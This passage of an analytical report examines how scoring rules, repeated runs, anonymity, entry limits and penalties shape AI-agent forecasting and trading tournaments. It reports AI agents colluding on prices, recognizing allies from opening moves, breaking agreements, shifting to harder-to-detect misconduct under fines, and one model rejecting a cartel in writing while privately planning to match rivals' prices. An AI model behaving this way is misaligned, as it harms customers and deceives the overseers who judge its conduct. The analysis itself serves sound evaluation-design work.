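The squared rule makes small differences in rank matter much less than they would under a winner-take-all rule. GreeneiBot2 won with a total of 5,442, and Preseen-Atlas came second with 5,293. The difference between their average scores per question, 18.9 and 18.3, is well within the margin of error. A winner-take-all rule would give GreeneiBot2 the whole $50,000, while the squared rule pays first place about 6% more than second. Tenth place earns almost half as much as first.

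Squaring the total still rewards some gambling. The average squared total equals the square of the average total plus the variance, so if two bots have the same average total, the one with less predictable scores earns more on average. For GreeneiBot2, the variance adds only about 1% to the expected prize, judging by its published margin of error. It adds a larger percentage for weaker bots, and a bot with an expected total of zero wins money only through luck.

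Metaculus offers bots three kinds of contest for prizes:

| Contest | Prize pool | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal, three times a year | About $50,000 | 300–500, in all formats |
| MiniBench, every two weeks | About $1,000 | About 60, written automatically |
| Numeric questions | About $7,000 | Forecasts updated for as long as each question is open |

Metaculus designed MiniBench to give fast feedback and make it easier to take part. But with 60 questions instead of 297, the margins of error are about 2.2 times as wide. If the squared rule applied there, the variance bonus for a bot like GreeneiBot2 would be about 5%. Unlike the seasonal contest, the numeric contest gives bots a reason to react quickly to news.

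Adding up scores instead of averaging them has a drawback too, since bots that answer fewer questions can rank low despite high averages. Two bots, which answered 51 and 137 questions, had averages good enough for the top five but finished 41st and 21st. Metaculus accepts this because a high average on a few questions may be luck. The rule also rewards bots for answering every question, so a bot that is excellent on one topic but skips the rest will rank low.

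### Repeated runs and longer contests

Running a tournament many times reduces the effect of luck on the ranking. Tit for Tat won 63% of the reruns of Axelrod's second tournament, but an organizer who ran the tournament 25 times and chose the program with the most wins would pick Tit for Tat about 96% of the time.

Large bets take longer to average out. If the organizer of the earlier six-way trading contest ranked the entrants by their average return over several independent runs, the risky entrant's chances would be:

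| Runs averaged | Risky entrant wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 25 | 18% |
| 100 | 6% |

Five runs, the number Andon Labs uses for its single-agent scores, barely reduce the risky entrant's advantage. Its chance of winning falls to roughly one in six, an equal share, only after about 25 runs. The runs also need different market conditions, since replaying the same days repeats the same luck. If a bug works every time, more runs make the entrant that found it a more reliable winner.

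Longer contests give hidden risks more time to appear. The crash strategy has an 82% chance of avoiding a crash for 20 periods, 37% for 100 and 8% for 250. The best real evidence is a single case, the first season of Alpha Arena, whose two leaders lost most of their early gains before the end. Nobody seems to have tested whether a contest's length changes who wins by running the same AI traders in short and long contests. In markets where entrants can influence prices, extra time also helps them build cartels and punish defectors.

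### Strangers, false names and entry limits

Unfamiliar opponents can break up collusion, at least for a while. When Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs were given new opponents, their profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, but they soon learned to collude again. To prevent this, an organizer would have to keep changing the opponents or stop the programs from learning during the contest. Entrants could still do well by exploiting forgiving opponents.

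Hiding identities is meant to prevent favoritism between entrants that recognize each other. The models in the July round of Vending-Bench Arena colluded despite their pseudonyms, but no matching round used real names, so the effect of hiding names is untested. Hiding names can't prevent all favoritism, because programs can recognize allies from their opening moves alone, as the Southampton programs did.

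Metaculus hid the forecasts of its professional human forecasters from the bots, which could otherwise have scored well easily by copying them. This made copying impossible, but nobody can say how much it prevented without a comparison contest in which bots could see the forecasts.

Limits on entries have worked poorly. Teams still took three of the top four places in a 2005 prisoner's dilemma contest that allowed 20 entries per institution. A limit of one is stricter, but enforcing it requires knowing who owns each entry. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows one prize-eligible bot per user, bans human involvement in the forecasts and reserves the right to inspect the code. Without that limit, ten copies of a good bot could collect roughly ten shares of the prize money. Entering a bot that sacrifices its own score to help another would be much less useful than in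 the prisoner's dilemma, because its bad forecasts would raise the peer scores of everyone else who answered the same questions. Metaculus has published no comparison of results with and without the limit, so its effect on these tournaments is untested.

### Penalties and what agents hide

Penalties for misconduct have worked in only some experiments. Garra's penalty based on expected damages nearly eliminated high prices, but a higher removal rate didn't deter the agents in MemeEconomy. Those agents knew the rate, so evidently a penalty that changes an agent's earnings doesn't always change its behavior.

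An agent that does respond to penalties may switch to misconduct that is harder to catch. Suppose an open cartel would earn an agent $500 and has a 40% chance of detection, while silently matching a rival's high price would earn $300 and has a 5% chance. If a detected agent only loses its gain, the cartel is worth $300 on average and silent matching $285. With an additional fine of $1,000, the cartel loses $100 on average, but silent matching still earns $235. The fine would have to exceed $5,700 to make silent matching unprofitable. An organizer that counted only cartel emails would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone, because customers would still be paying high prices.

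Something similar may already happen without fines, as when Claude Fable 5 turned down a cartel in writing but privately planned to match its rivals' prices. Garra's penalty avoided part of this problem because it depended on the damage from high prices, which an agent can't reduce by choosing its words more carefully. But some kinds of misconduct don't leave such a visible result. A balance sheet, for example, doesn't show whether an agent got good terms from a supplier by lying or by bargaining well.

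### Conduct beside the rank or inside the score

An organizer that deducts points for misconduct has to decide how much to deduct for each offense. In the July round of Vending-Bench Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400 and two broken agreements, Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and 11, and Kimi K3 with $3,200 and one. A deduction of less than $380 per broken agreement wouldn't change the order. Between $380 and $4,200, Kimi K3 would move up to second, and above $4,200 it would win. Nothing in the contest shows which deduction is right, and a reader who saw only the final score wouldn't know that the organizer had chosen one.

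With a deduction, entrants also know what misconduct costs. If breaking an agreement costs $400 and brings in $600, an agent that maximizes its score will break it. Developers who train on the score would also train their agents to avoid misconduct that the organizer's detector catches, but this may not discourage misconduct that it misses.

If the organizer publishes conduct in a separate column, a company choosing an agent to negotiate with its suppliers can reject one that broke 11 agreements, however much money it made. The column won't stop an agent that optimizes only for rank from breaking agreements, because it doesn't affect rank. The detector stays more trustworthy as long as nobody trains against it, but once customers start choosing agents with low numbers in the conduct column, developers will have a reason to train for those numbers too. No tournament has published the same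 results both with conduct counted in the score and with it listed separately to see which leads to better behavior.
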